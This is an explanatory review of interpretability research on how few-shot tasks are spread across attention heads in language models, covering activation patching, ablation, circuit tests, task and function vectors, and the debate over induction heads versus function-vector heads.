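# How in-context tasks are spread across attention heads, and whether a small circuit can summarise them

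## What does it mean for a task to be spread across attention heads?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. When the text starts with a few examples of a task, a capable model will often perform the task on a new input, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning, or few-shot learning when the examples are pairs of inputs and outputs. For example, given the few-shot prompt "France -> Paris, Japan -> Tokyo, India -> Delhi, Egypt ->", the model continues with "Cairo".

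If we change the examples to "France -> euro, Japan -> yen, India -> rupee" and keep the rest, the right continuation becomes "pound". The weights and the final input are the same, so the two answers must differ because of something in the model's internal activity. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, have tried to find the parts of the model that carry this difference. They mainly suspect attention heads, small components of which a model has hundreds or thousands. In some experiments, a handful of heads seems to be enough. In others, dozens or hundreds of heads each contribute a little, so the task is spread across them.

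*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses the term in-context learning more broadly, to mean that a model predicts late tokens of a text better than early ones. It measures this by comparing the average loss (the penalty for a poor prediction) on the 500th token with that on the 50th. This score covers every use of context and can't isolate a single task, so researchers looking for a task inside a model rely on few-shot prompts. These prompts differ in how much the model must learn from them. When the task is to name a country's capital, the model has already seen the capital of Egypt in training, and the examples only need to indicate which relation to apply. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026), a preprint on three models of three to four billion parameters, instead uses invented labels, with "bar" after complaints and "foo"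 after compliments, so the model can get the pairing only from the prompt.

### A running sum at every token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector of numbers for each token position and updates it layer by layer. This running state is the residual stream. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write its value at the last position after layer l as

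h(l) = h(l−1) + m(l) + a(l,1) + … + a(l,J)

where a(l,1) to a(l,J) are the outputs of the layer's J attention heads and m(l) is the output of its multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that transforms the vector at a single position. Layers only ever add to the stream. Its final value is therefore the embedding of the token, the vector the model starts from, plus everything that heads and MLPs have written since, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, show by unrolling the recursion. GPT-2 small, a model from 2019 that many interpretability studies use, has 12 layers of 12 heads, which puts 144 head outputs into the sum. Qwen3-4B, one of Gao and Gao's three models, has 1,152.

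In the standard design, each layer's MLP reads the stream after that layer's heads have written to it, and every later layer reads the result. A head can therefore affect the answer directly, by adding to the final sum, or indirectly, through later components that use its output.

An attention head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each position up to and including that one. It turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, then adds the weighted average of the value vectors to the current position's stream. An MLP applies the same function to each position separately, without access to the others. Without heads, the state at the last arrow of the example prompt would therefore depend only on the arrow and its position. Both prompts end in the same arrow at the same position (if every word is one token), so the information that makes the model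 answer "Cairo" after one and "pound" after the other must have reached that arrow through attention heads.

The most familiar type is the induction head, which attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of that token coming next. Olsson and colleagues define it by these two properties, prefix matching and copying, on repeated sequences of random tokens. It depends on a head in an earlier layer that records at each position which token came before. At the last arrow of the capital prompt, an induction head would attend to "Paris", "Tokyo" and "Delhi", the tokens after the earlier arrows, and promote them. These tokens have the right format, but the correct answer, "Cairo", appears nowhere in the prompt, so literal copying cannot be the whole mechanism.

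### Measuring one head

Four measures recur in this research. The numbers that illustrate them here are invented and all belong to the capital prompt.

Suppose the model gives "Cairo" a probability of 0.59 and "pound" a probability of 0.08. The margin is the natural logarithm of the first probability minus that of the second. Here it is 2.0 nats, which means "Cairo" is about seven times as likely as "pound". If the currency prompt gives a margin of −2.0 nats for the same two words, the margins for the two prompts differ by 4 nats.

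Researchers prefer the margin to plain probability because of the sum above. The output layer turns the final state into a score, or logit, for each token, and the margin is the difference between two logits. When a component adds something to the stream, it also adds something to the margin. The effect on probability is less regular. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. They also warn that the margin can rise because the wrong answer has become less likely, which happens when an intervention damages the model, so it helps to look at both answers separately.

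The direct contribution of a component is the part of the margin that it writes itself. It is calculated by projecting the component's term in the final sum onto the residual-stream direction that the output layer uses to favour "Cairo" over "pound", then dividing by a scale factor common to all components. These contributions add up to the margin. In the example, the embedding might supply 0.1 nats, the MLPs 0.6 and the heads 1.3, including 0.3 from one head, A. The identity is exact, and its two sides differed by 0.045 nats on average when Gao and Gao computed them for Qwen3-4B. But direct contribution counts only the last component to write the information, so if head A merely passed on what an earlier head had collected, the earlier head scores zero.

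Ablation replaces a component's output and measures what the model loses. The replacement can be zero, an average, or the component's output on another prompt, and the choice can greatly affect the result. Setting head A to zero might cut the margin from 2.0 to 1.1, three times its direct contribution, because later components receive an input unlike any in training. Replacing its output with the average over many capital prompts might leave 1.9, but this can understate the head's importance because those prompts all share the same task, so the average still contains information about it. An average over prompts for many different tasks removes that information and might leave 1.7. Resampling with the head's output on the currency prompt might leave 1.4, since the head now pushes the model towards "pound".

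The same problem arises outside toy examples. When Gao and Gao kept only a named set of heads and replaced the others with averages over ordinary text, the margin on one set of prompts fell from +1.13 to −0.79 nats. Keeping a random set of the same size was about as bad, at −0.83. The two sets gave distinguishable results only when the averages were taken over closely matched prompts.

Activation patching copies an activation from one prompt's run into another's. It takes three runs, which Zhang and Nanda (2023) call clean, corrupted and patched in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. Here the clean run uses the capital prompt and the corrupted run uses the currency prompt. If copying head A's output from the clean run into the corrupted run raises the margin from −2.0 to −1.2, the head has restored 0.8 of a possible 4 nats, a normalised effect of 0.2. Copying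 in the opposite direction is the resampling ablation just described. The method is precise because both prompts list countries and arrows. Patching a head that only detects a list of pairs therefore has no effect, and any effect that is measured concerns the choice between capitals and currencies.

That precision also makes the result depend on how the experimenter corrupts the prompt. Zhang and Nanda searched GPT-2 small for the heads behind a name-completion task, once by swapping one name for another and once by adding random noise to the name's embedding. The two methods identified different heads. With noise, one head that earlier work had found helpful looked harmful, probably because the noise put the model into a state that no real text produces. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping names instead of adding noise.

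### Inserting a head and removing it

A head is at least partly sufficient for the answer if inserting it restores the answer, and necessary if removing it destroys the answer. The sufficient heads and the necessary heads can be different. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with logic gates, which the capital prompt can also illustrate. Suppose four heads, P, Q, R and S, account for the whole difference between the prompts. The margin starts at −2. It rises by 2 if P or Q (or both) carries the capital signal, and by another 2 if R and S both carry it. Removing a head here means replacing its output with its output from the currency prompt.

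| Heads | Inserted into the currency prompt (margin −2 before) | Removed from the capital prompt (margin +2 before) |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | +2 |
| R | −2 | 0 |
| P and Q | 0 | 0 |
| R and S | 0 | 0 |

Inserting heads one at a time identifies P and Q, while removing them one at a time identifies R and S. Removing P alone changes nothing because Q compensates for its loss, even though the two together account for half of the difference.

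A head can also look idle because its effect is small. Twenty heads that each add 0.05 nats add a full nat together, but the effect of any one is hard to distinguish from variation between prompts. Gao and Gao report a group roughly like this, in which removing a single head lost at most 0.09 nats and removing twenty together lost 0.74. Comparing the loss from removing the group with the sum of the single-head losses can separate the two explanations. They are equal if small effects add up, and the group loss is larger if the heads compensate for one another.

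Some heads also push the model towards the wrong answer, so removing a group of heads can improve the margin.

### Circuits and their three tests

A circuit is a named set of components and connections that someone proposes as the source of a behaviour. The standard tests for circuits come from *Interpretability in the Wild* by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). They studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence that first mentions Mary and John together and then breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", the name that has occurred only once. For this task, called indirect object identification, they proposed a circuit of 26 heads. Their score F is the average logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one, and the full model scores 3.56. To score a circuit, they replace the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences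 containing three unrelated names. Averaging over the original sentences would have preserved the clue that one name occurs twice.

A circuit is faithful if it scores about as high as the whole model. The circuit Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small scored within 0.46 of the whole model, reaching 87% of its performance. Barez and colleagues note, however, that many authors call a circuit faithful only if removing it also destroys the behaviour. Scoring about as high as the model is a weak test on its own. In the four-head example, the circuit {P, R, S} reproduces the full margin of +2 but omits Q. GPT-2 small has real cases of this. Three heads copy the right name to the output, but when Wang and colleagues removed all three, the score dropped by only 5% because other heads took over the copying.

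A completeness test can detect the omission. It removes the same subset of the circuit's heads from both the circuit and the full model, then compares their scores, which should stay close whichever subset is removed. Removing P from {P, R, S} lowers the circuit's score to 0, while the full model stays at +2 because it still has Q. Checking every subset is difficult because a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million of them. Random subsets revealed no serious gap in the circuit for "Mary", but a step-by-step search for the worst subset found a difference of up to 3.09, on a scale where the full model scores 3.56.

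A circuit is minimal if it has no unnecessary parts. The test is lenient, because a head passes if removing it affects the score once some other part of the circuit has been removed. In the circuit {P, Q, R, S}, for example, P passes because it is indispensable when Q is missing. All 26 heads passed, although removing some of them changed the score by little more than 1%. Barez and colleagues observe that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that circuits typically explain 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour.

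### Spread over what?

Heads are the most common unit of counting, but a task can be spread or concentrated in other respects too, and these vary independently.

A task can be spread over layers. Early heads may collect the output words, later heads combine them, and still later heads write the answer. Patching can hide these steps because the residual stream at a late layer already contains the results of the earlier layers. Copying that one state can restore the answer even if the model needed ten layers to build it.

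A task can also be spread over token positions. On the capital prompt, the model may do part of the work at "Paris", "Tokyo" and "Delhi", and part at the last arrow. So Wang and colleagues count pairs of a head and a position, and their 26 heads make up 1.1% of those pairs. An ablation at the last arrow tests only how the model reads out what the earlier positions hold, not how that information got there.

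Finally, we can count directions in the residual stream instead of heads. The stream has thousands of dimensions, and a feature such as "answer with a capital" may correspond to one direction, which need not line up with any single coordinate. Twenty heads that each add 0.1 units along the same direction count as twenty components, but together they add a single vector of length 2. Function vectors exploit this by summing the average outputs of selected heads into one vector that can induce a task when added to the stream. A single head's output can also vary along many directions.

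A simple way to measure how widely an effect is spread across heads is to sort them by contribution and count how many it takes to reach 50% and 80% of the total. Suppose twenty heads contribute 2 nats in total, with 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 from the top four and 0.05 from each of the other sixteen. Three heads reach half and twelve reach 80%. The gap between the two counts reflects the long tail of small contributions. Gao and Gao measured direct contributions to the change in margin between prompts with opposite right answers, and needed 14 heads for half and 46 for 80% in Qwen3-4B. In SmolLM3-3B they needed 8 and 45, so the effect was more concentrated in the top heads but the tail was nearly the same. Although 46 heads are far more than a handful, they are only 4% of the heads in Qwen3-4B.

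Opposing heads distort these counts by shrinking the total. If the invented example had a twenty-first head that contributed −0.5 nats, the total would fall to 1.5 nats. Two heads would then reach half of it and four would reach 80%, although the supporting heads had not changed. Such a count means little unless the contributions of opposing heads are reported with it.

If many weak heads produce a behaviour, can any short description still predict its size? A list of every head and its measured contribution can always describe the behaviour, but it records only one set of prompts and can run to hundreds of entries. A short description would use a few quantities, perhaps a direction, the size of a group of heads and the typical strength of its members, to predict how far the margin moves when someone removes half the group or adds six more examples. If the contributions simply add, the prediction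 requires only multiplication. Heads that compensate for one another, or later layers that respond to the change, would make this calculation inaccurate.

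## How was a task found in the output of a few heads?

In 2023, two groups independently found that they could take part of a model's internal activity on a few-shot prompt, insert it into a prompt without examples, and get the model to perform the task on a new input. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) copied the whole residual stream at one position. The idea that a few heads carry a task comes mainly from Todd and colleagues, who traced the effect to the outputs of particular attention heads.

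### Copying the state at the last arrow

Hendel and colleagues suspected that the model divides the work between its layers. The early layers would compress the examples into a vector, and the later layers would apply that vector to the query. They write this as

T([S, x]) = f(x; θ), with θ = A(S)

where T is the model, S the examples and x the query. A stands for the early layers, which compute the vector θ from the examples, and f for the later layers, which need only θ and x.

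An ordinary few-shot run can't test this idea because it doesn't separate the two stages. On the capital prompt, the early layers at the last arrow can attend to "Egypt", so the state there may already contain "Cairo" as well as the task. The later layers can also attend to the examples again instead of using what the early layers computed.

Hendel and colleagues ruled out both possibilities. They ran the few-shot prompt with a dummy query, such as "Chile" instead of "Egypt", and saved the residual stream at the last arrow after some layer L. This saved state is the task vector. Then they ran the real query alone, "Egypt ->", and replaced the state at its arrow after layer L with the task vector. The later layers had access to "Egypt" and the task vector, but not to any examples. If the model answers "Cairo", the vector must have carried the task, since any specific answer in it would have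 been "Santiago". They chose L by testing different layers on a development set, and an intermediate layer worked best.

They tested 18 tasks with single-token answers on seven open models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. With the task vector, the models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with examples in the prompt. Without examples or the vector, accuracy was 10–20%. For LLaMA 13B, average accuracy was 15% with the query alone, 79% with the vector and 87% with the examples.

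Results on individual tasks varied much more. LLaMA 13B named 84% of capitals correctly with the vector and 86% with examples. But when Pythia 2.8B translated English into Spanish, the vector only raised accuracy from 10% to 26%, compared with 76% with examples. A few tasks were also poor tests. LLaMA 30B picked the first item of a list 96% of the time with neither examples nor the vector, so the vector could improve accuracy very little.

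In a second experiment, Hendel and colleagues left the examples in the prompt and inserted a vector from a different task. In one case, the examples turned verbs into the past tense, while the vector came from a prompt that turned verbs into gerunds. The model produced the gerund 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, it performed the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time. So the later layers rely mostly on the state at the last arrow, even when the examples are available.

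This locates the task at a position and a depth, but it doesn't identify any heads. In GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters and 16 heads per layer, the state after 12 layers includes the outputs of 192 heads. The task could be in one of them or in all of them. Hendel and colleagues note that they don't explain how the model forms or uses the vector.

### Scoring one head at a time

Todd and colleagues began with a similar experiment. They averaged GPT-J's state at the last token over many prompts that asked for antonyms, then added this average to the state of a prompt without examples. When they did this at layer 12, the model gave the right antonym 24.3% of the time. To get a stronger vector, they looked for the terms in the sum that produced the effect. They considered only attention heads, because no other component moves information between token positions.

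The first step is to find out what each head normally writes on a task. For every task t, they ran 100 prompts with ten examples each and averaged the output of head j in layer l at the last token:

ā(l,j,t) = average of a(l,j) over the prompts for task t

The countries differ from prompt to prompt, so averaging a head's outputs removes most of the information specific to Egypt or Peru and keeps what all the prompts have in common.

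Next, they shuffled the labels. The capital prompt might become "France -> Delhi, Japan -> Paris, India -> Tokyo, Egypt ->", which no longer shows how inputs relate to outputs. While the model processed this prompt, they replaced the output of a single head with its average from the intact prompts and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. They call this the head's causal indirect effect:

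CIE(l,j) = P(y | p̃, a(l,j) := ā(l,j,t)) − P(y | p̃)

Here p̃ is the shuffled prompt, y is the right answer, and := means the researchers overwrite the head's output. If "Cairo" has a probability of 0.30 on the shuffled prompt and 0.34 after the overwrite, the effect is 0.04.

They averaged this effect over 25 shuffled prompts per task and over all the tasks in the ranking set. For GPT-J there were 18 tasks, so each head's score rests on 450 prompts. With 448 heads, that comes to about 200,000 patched runs. Todd and colleagues then kept the set A of heads with the highest average scores and summed their average outputs on a task to get its function vector:

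v(t) = sum of ā(l,j,t) over all heads (l,j) in A

To test the vector, they added it to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, after a single layer. The set A is the same for every task and only the averages change, so the same ten heads of GPT-J produce one vector for capitals and another for antonyms. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) instead chooses the heads separately for each task, and reports that the resulting function vectors capture much the same information as task vectors.

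Adding the whole sum at one layer is a little artificial, because the heads belong to different layers. One of GPT-J's top ten heads is in layer 24, yet its average output is part of the vector that the main experiments add at layer 9. Todd and colleagues also tried adding each head's average output at its own layer. Peak accuracy was about the same overall, though lower on English–French translation and higher on the past tense. The vector's success therefore doesn't depend on moving late outputs to an early layer.

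Using shuffled labels affects what the score can detect. A shuffled capital prompt still shows countries followed by cities, so the model can already predict what kind of word comes next. A head that contributes only "answer with a city" therefore adds little, and it may score low even if it matters when there are no examples. The score is also a difference in probability rather than in the margin, so it depends on how likely the answer was to begin with.

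### How much the vectors restored

The main results cover six tasks: antonyms, capitalising a word, capitals of countries, English–French translation, the past tense and plurals. Todd and colleagues added each vector about a third of the way through the model. The table gives the average accuracy before and after.

| Model | Shuffled labels | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 39.1% → 90.8% | 5.5% → 57.5% |
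| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 32.5% → 90.7% | 6.7% → 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% → 96.5% | 8.2% → 83.8% |

These percentages cover only queries that the model already answered correctly with ten examples, so they measure how much of the model's existing ability the vector restores. If a model solved 80% of all queries with examples and the vector worked on 57.5% of them, these successes would make up 46% of all queries. Todd and colleagues also tested GPT-J without this filter and got almost the same results, with slight drops on a few tasks.

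Prompts with shuffled labels already show the format and the kind of answer, so the vector has less to supply, and the larger gains there don't mean that it is more complete. Prompts without examples are a stricter test, and the results are uneven. In one set of runs with GPT-J, the vector gave the right capital 83.2% of the time but the right past tense only 19.7% of the time. On 34 further tasks, average accuracy was 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2 70B. In GPT-J, the vectors for synonyms, sentiment and the sport a person plays had little effect.

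The vectors that worked also worked on text in a different format from the original prompts. Todd and colleagues put words into ordinary sentences, such as one that stops after saying that a word "means", and had GPT-J continue them. Adding the antonym vector raised the share of continuations with the correct antonym from 1.5% to 55.2%. This makes it unlikely that the heads only encode a pattern of questions and answers.

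The ten heads even did better than the full state. When Todd and colleagues added the average of the whole residual stream to GPT-J at the same depth, accuracy without examples reached only 9.5%, compared with 57.5% for the function vector. The full state can still convey the task, since GPT-J named 72% of capitals correctly when Hendel and colleagues overwrote its state instead of adding to it. A likely explanation is that adding the full state also brings in material that interferes with the new prompt, and that selecting heads leaves most of it out.

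### How few is a few?

Todd and colleagues describe the heads they selected as a small number, which is accurate as a share of each model's total. The table gives both counts for each model.

| Model | Layers × heads per layer | All heads | Selected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 28 × 16 | 448 | 10 | 2.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 20 | 2.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 × 40 | 1,600 | 50 | 3.1% |
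| GPT-NeoX | 44 × 64 | 2,816 | 50 | 1.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 80 × 64 | 5,120 | 100 | 2.0% |

The selected heads make up about 2% of all attention heads in both GPT-J and Llama 2 70B, but their number grows from 10 to 100. It is hard to call a hundred heads "a few", and working out what each one does would take a long time.

The share of heads is also steady because researchers chose it, not because they discovered it in the models. Todd and colleagues chose ten heads for GPT-J because accuracy on most tasks began to level off around that number, although some tasks kept improving with more. For larger models, they increased the number roughly in proportion to the total. Later work followed this rule. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (2024) uses 20 heads for Pythia 6.9B because that model has as many heads as Llama 2 7B.

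Other studies have used more heads. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, built their function vectors for Llama 2 7B from 100 heads, almost 10% of the total and five times as many as Todd and colleagues used in the same model. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) ranked the heads in Llama 3 8B by a score for recognising the task and tested vectors built from the top 1% to 10%. Accuracy kept rising until about 7%, or some 70 heads. Todd and colleagues ranked heads differently, so the two plateaus aren't directly comparable, but this result doesn't support a natural limit at 2%. The paper concludes that heads at different ranks contribute additively and that no small group of exceptional heads dominates.

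The scores of individual heads are small too. In GPT-J, the strongest head raises the probability of the right answer by about 0.053 on average. The maximum is 0.047 in Llama 2 7B and 0.037 in Llama 2 70B, so no single head in these models comes close to restoring the task in this test. The maximum is lowest in Llama 2 70B, which has over eleven times as many heads as GPT-J. That would fit tasks being spread across more heads in larger models, though different training and different sets of tasks could also lower the maximum.

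The method adds the ten highest-scoring heads to the function vector in full and discards the rest, even if the tenth and eleventh have nearly equal scores. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) finds that these scores pile up at zero, with a long tail of higher values, and concludes that only a few heads have a measurable causal effect. But effects too small to measure individually could still be large together. Suppose each of the 438 heads that Todd and colleagues left out in GPT-J raised the probability of the right answer by 0.001. Each would be nearly invisible in a histogram, but if the effects added up, they would come to 0.44, while the top ten could supply at most 0.53. We can't tell from the scores whether this happens, and Todd and colleagues never inserted the weak heads as a group to compare them with the strong ones.

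Inserting heads one at a time also misses pairs like R and S in the earlier four-head example, which have an effect only together. Yang and colleagues criticise the selection of heads for ignoring such interactions. The measurement also covers only the last token, so it leaves out what a head contributes at "Paris" or "Tokyo".

Different sets of heads seem able to supply a usable vector, so finding one such set doesn't show that the other heads play no part in the task. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) ranks heads without patching any of them. It predicts each head's output from the head's average attention between pairs of tokens in a large body of text, then measures how far the actual output departs from the prediction. A large departure suggests that the head is responding to the particular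 context. Selecting heads this way takes a single forward pass, and the resulting vectors transfer tasks about as well as those from the patching method. But in Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, the two methods share only five or six of their ten heads.

In GPT-J, the ten selected heads are mostly in the early-middle layers. At the last token, they attend most strongly to the outputs of the examples, as induction heads would. But only three of them scored high on the standard test for induction heads. The other seven show this attention pattern on few-shot prompts but do not behave like induction heads elsewhere.

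*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) averages each head's score over 37 tasks and calls those with high scores "function-vector heads". Only removal experiments can show whether the model also depends on these heads.

### What remains for the later layers

Even a complete list of these heads would describe only part of the mechanism, because a function vector doesn't contain the answer. When Todd and colleagues added the capital vector to a prompt about South Africa, the log-probability of "Pret", the start of "Pretoria", rose by 4.7 nats, while that of "London" rose by 1.3. When they added the same vector to a prompt about Syria, the largest increase was for "Damascus", at 4.9 nats. Since the same vector favoured a different city each time, the later layers must have combined it with the country in the prompt.

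A vector that only encodes the right list of words also works less well. Todd and colleagues projected the capital vector onto the vocabulary, and the top tokens were "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid". They built a second vector that gave nearly the same probabilities over the whole vocabulary. With this vector, the model produced the right capital only 29.0% of the time, compared with 83.2% for the original. The gap was smaller for antonyms, 39.6% against 48.2%, so the output words may account for much of the effect in some tasks.

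Antonyms also rule out the simple explanation that the vector, v, is a fixed step from one word's embedding to another's. If adding v turned "big" into "small", adding it again would have to turn "small" back into "big". Adding v twice would then change nothing, which is possible only if v is zero.

Todd and colleagues found further evidence in how depth changes the effect of their vectors. The vectors work best in the early and middle layers, and accuracy falls sharply about two thirds of the way through the model (after layer 48 of 80 in Llama 2 70B). If a vector only had to reach the output unchanged, it should work at least as well near the end. They concluded that the vector triggers nonlinear computations in later layers.

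The drop with depth is weaker evidence for this than it first appeared. Yang and colleagues trained vectors by gradient descent instead of summing head outputs, and these still had some effect in late layers where function vectors had failed. They also found that later layers transform an inserted vector in a largely linear way. Vectors inserted early are mostly rotated towards the tokens the task needs, while those inserted late are mostly scaled. A function vector may therefore fail in late layers because it misses the rotation that earlier layers would normally have applied. Later components must still use the query, though, because the same vector leads to Pretoria on one prompt and Damascus on another. The 2% of heads that make up a function vector supply the instruction, and that figure excludes the components that carry it out.

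## How much few-shot performance is lost when heads are removed?

Adding the average outputs of ten heads to GPT-J can induce a task, but only ablation can show whether the model relies on those heads when its prompt contains examples. Much of the work on removing heads responds to a 2022 proposal by Olsson and colleagues that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in large transformers.

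### Induction heads and the loss on late tokens

Olsson and colleagues measured how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th throughout the training of 34 models. In models with at least two layers, this difference grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats within a short window early in training. Induction heads formed in the same window. The timing suggests that induction heads contributed to the improvement, but both changes could have a common cause. For example, the model might learn at this point to pass information between layers, which would make many other mechanisms possible too.

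Two interventions gave stronger evidence. An induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer, so an ordinary one-layer model can't form one. When an architectural change let each head mix the previous token's key with the current one, one-layer models also developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. The second intervention was to remove heads from small trained models. In those with up to six layers and no MLPs, almost all of the drop in loss seemed to come from induction heads.

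The evidence was weaker for other models. In small models with MLPs, removing heads showed that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but gave only moderate support for the claim that they account for most of it. Heads and MLPs can interact, so the loss from removing a head is a less direct measure of its importance. In the full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues removed no heads, and their evidence was mainly correlational.

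Some induction heads in a 13-billion-parameter model do more than copy. One test used lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3". Each line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, and the number gave the category of the pair. At the colons, one head placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. The same head scored 0.94 out of 1 for prefix matching on random tokens. These results made it plausible that induction heads also handle few-shot tasks, although a few selected examples can't show how often they do.

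### Removing the least important heads first

Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, studied a much larger model, OPT-66B from Meta. It has 64 layers of 72 heads, or 4,608 heads in total. Testing every head separately on every task would have taken too long, so they estimated each head's importance from a gradient:

I(h) = average of |a(h) · ∂L/∂a(h)|

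Here a(h) is the head's output and L is the loss on the right answer. The product estimates how much the loss would change if the output shrank to zero, assuming the loss changes linearly with the output.

They then set the least important 10% of heads to zero, tested the model, removed the next 10%, and so on. The tests covered 14 tasks, mostly question answering and commonsense reasoning, with zero, one or five examples in the prompt. Average accuracy changed little until about 70% of the heads were gone. Accuracy fell sooner when they removed MLPs, starting after about 20% were gone without examples in the prompt and after about 10% with examples.

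Heads are clearly not equally important in this model, but the remaining 30% is still almost 1,400 heads. That number is an upper limit on how many the tasks need, because Bansal and colleagues ranked the heads only once, and updating the ranking after each removal might have left fewer. The result also isn't specific to learning from examples, since accuracy held up about as well when the prompt contained no examples. The remaining heads must do everything the tasks require, including reading the question.

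Tasks share many of their important heads. The importance rankings for any two tasks were positively correlated, though sometimes weakly. The correlation was 0.13 between ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension task, and COPA, a task about causes and effects. Even so, the top 30% of heads for ReCoRD included 71% of the top 30% for COPA, compared with the 30% expected by chance.

To check whether the important heads were also induction heads, Bansal and colleagues scored every head on the two properties that define induction heads, prefix matching and copying. They then tracked how much of the model's total for each score remained as they removed unimportant heads. Most of the prefix-matching score survived the first 20% of removals, and it fell steeply only after 40%. The copying score fell steadily from the start, so even heads that the model could spare had some ability to copy. Prefix matching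 is therefore the better sign of an important head. The study didn't remove the induction heads to measure the effect, so it shows only a correlation between importance and these scores.

### Separating induction heads from function-vector heads

Crosbie and Shutova (2024) removed induction heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. Removing even a small number lowered performance on abstract pattern-recognition tasks by up to about 32%, to near random guessing. On language tasks, the models lost most of the benefit of examples.

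This seems to confirm that induction heads matter in models far larger than the ones Olsson and colleagues removed heads from. But a head with a high induction score may also carry information about the task, as function-vector heads do. Removing it would then remove both functions, and the drop in performance might have little to do with induction.

Yin and Steinhardt, in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tried to separate the two. They studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. They gave each head two scores. For the induction score, they gave the model a sequence of 50 random tokens, repeated once. The score is the share of attention that the head places, at each repeated token, on the token that followed it the first time. The function-vector score is the causal indirect effect from Todd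 and colleagues.

The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score were mostly different heads. Seven of the 12 models had no head in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was between 5% and 15%. The scores were still related, because in most models the top function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. In Pythia 6.9B, which has 1,024 heads, that is roughly rank 50 to 100. Removing the top 10% of heads by induction score would therefore also remove many function-vector heads.

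Yin and Steinhardt first removed 1% to 20% of heads, ranked by each score, without correcting for this overlap. In Pythia 6.9B, this is about 10 to 205 heads. They removed each head by replacing its output with its average over their task dataset, then tested the model on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. They had not used any of these tasks to choose the function-vector heads. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy the most, followed by removing induction heads and then random heads. The difference between removing function-vector heads and removing induction heads shrank as they removed more heads.

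They then repeated the removals. When removing induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% by function-vector score and took the next one on the list. When removing function-vector heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% by induction score. In models above one billion parameters, removing induction heads now lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads, but removing function-vector heads still lowered it substantially. Most of the damage from removing induction heads in the first experiment therefore seems to have come from heads that scored high on both measures.

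The gap between the two groups grew with model size. In Pythia 70M, removing either group had a similar effect, but this model is a poor test because its function-vector scores are all very low and its top 2% is a single head out of 48. Among the larger models, the scores show no clear trend with size. They are highest in Pythia 1B and 1.4B and very low in Llama 2 7B. The score can rank heads within a model, but it's a poor guide for comparing how much different models depend on them.

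The comparison also favours function-vector heads because their score measures an effect on the right answer in few-shot prompts, while the induction score measures attention on random tokens. This gives the first score an advantage in finding heads that affect few-shot accuracy, even when selection and testing use separate tasks. The experiment shows that the usual test for induction heads fails to pick out the heads that few-shot tasks depend on, but it doesn't show that those heads never use induction-like attention.

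Removing heads and inserting their outputs can also give conflicting evidence about how much those heads matter. In most of the 12 models, adding the function vector from the top 2% of heads to prompts with shuffled labels restored most of the lost accuracy. It did not in Pythia 2.8B, even though removing that model's function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing its induction heads.

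### Two measures of in-context learning

Yin and Steinhardt also measured how the removals affected the loss on late tokens, using 10,000 texts from the Pile, a large collection of English text. With the exclusion rule in place, models above about 345 million parameters lost more of the benefit of context when induction heads were removed than when function-vector heads were, the reverse of the result for few-shot accuracy. The difference shrank as models grew. In the smallest models, neither removal had much more effect than removing random heads.

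The two measures differ because ordinary text is often repetitive. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions for the opening of a Harry Potter book before and after induction heads formed, and found that most of the changes involved repeated sequences. The model became better at completing "Dursleys", a name that had already appeared, and worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. Copying from earlier text explains both changes, but it can't supply an answer that the prompt doesn't contain.

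The dispute over which heads drive in-context learning is partly about what "in-context learning" means. Yin and Steinhardt think the findings conflict mainly because studies chose different measures. But that can't explain Crosbie and Shutova's results, because they tested performance on tasks. Model size can't explain those results either, because both of Crosbie and Shutova's models are larger than any that Yin and Steinhardt studied.

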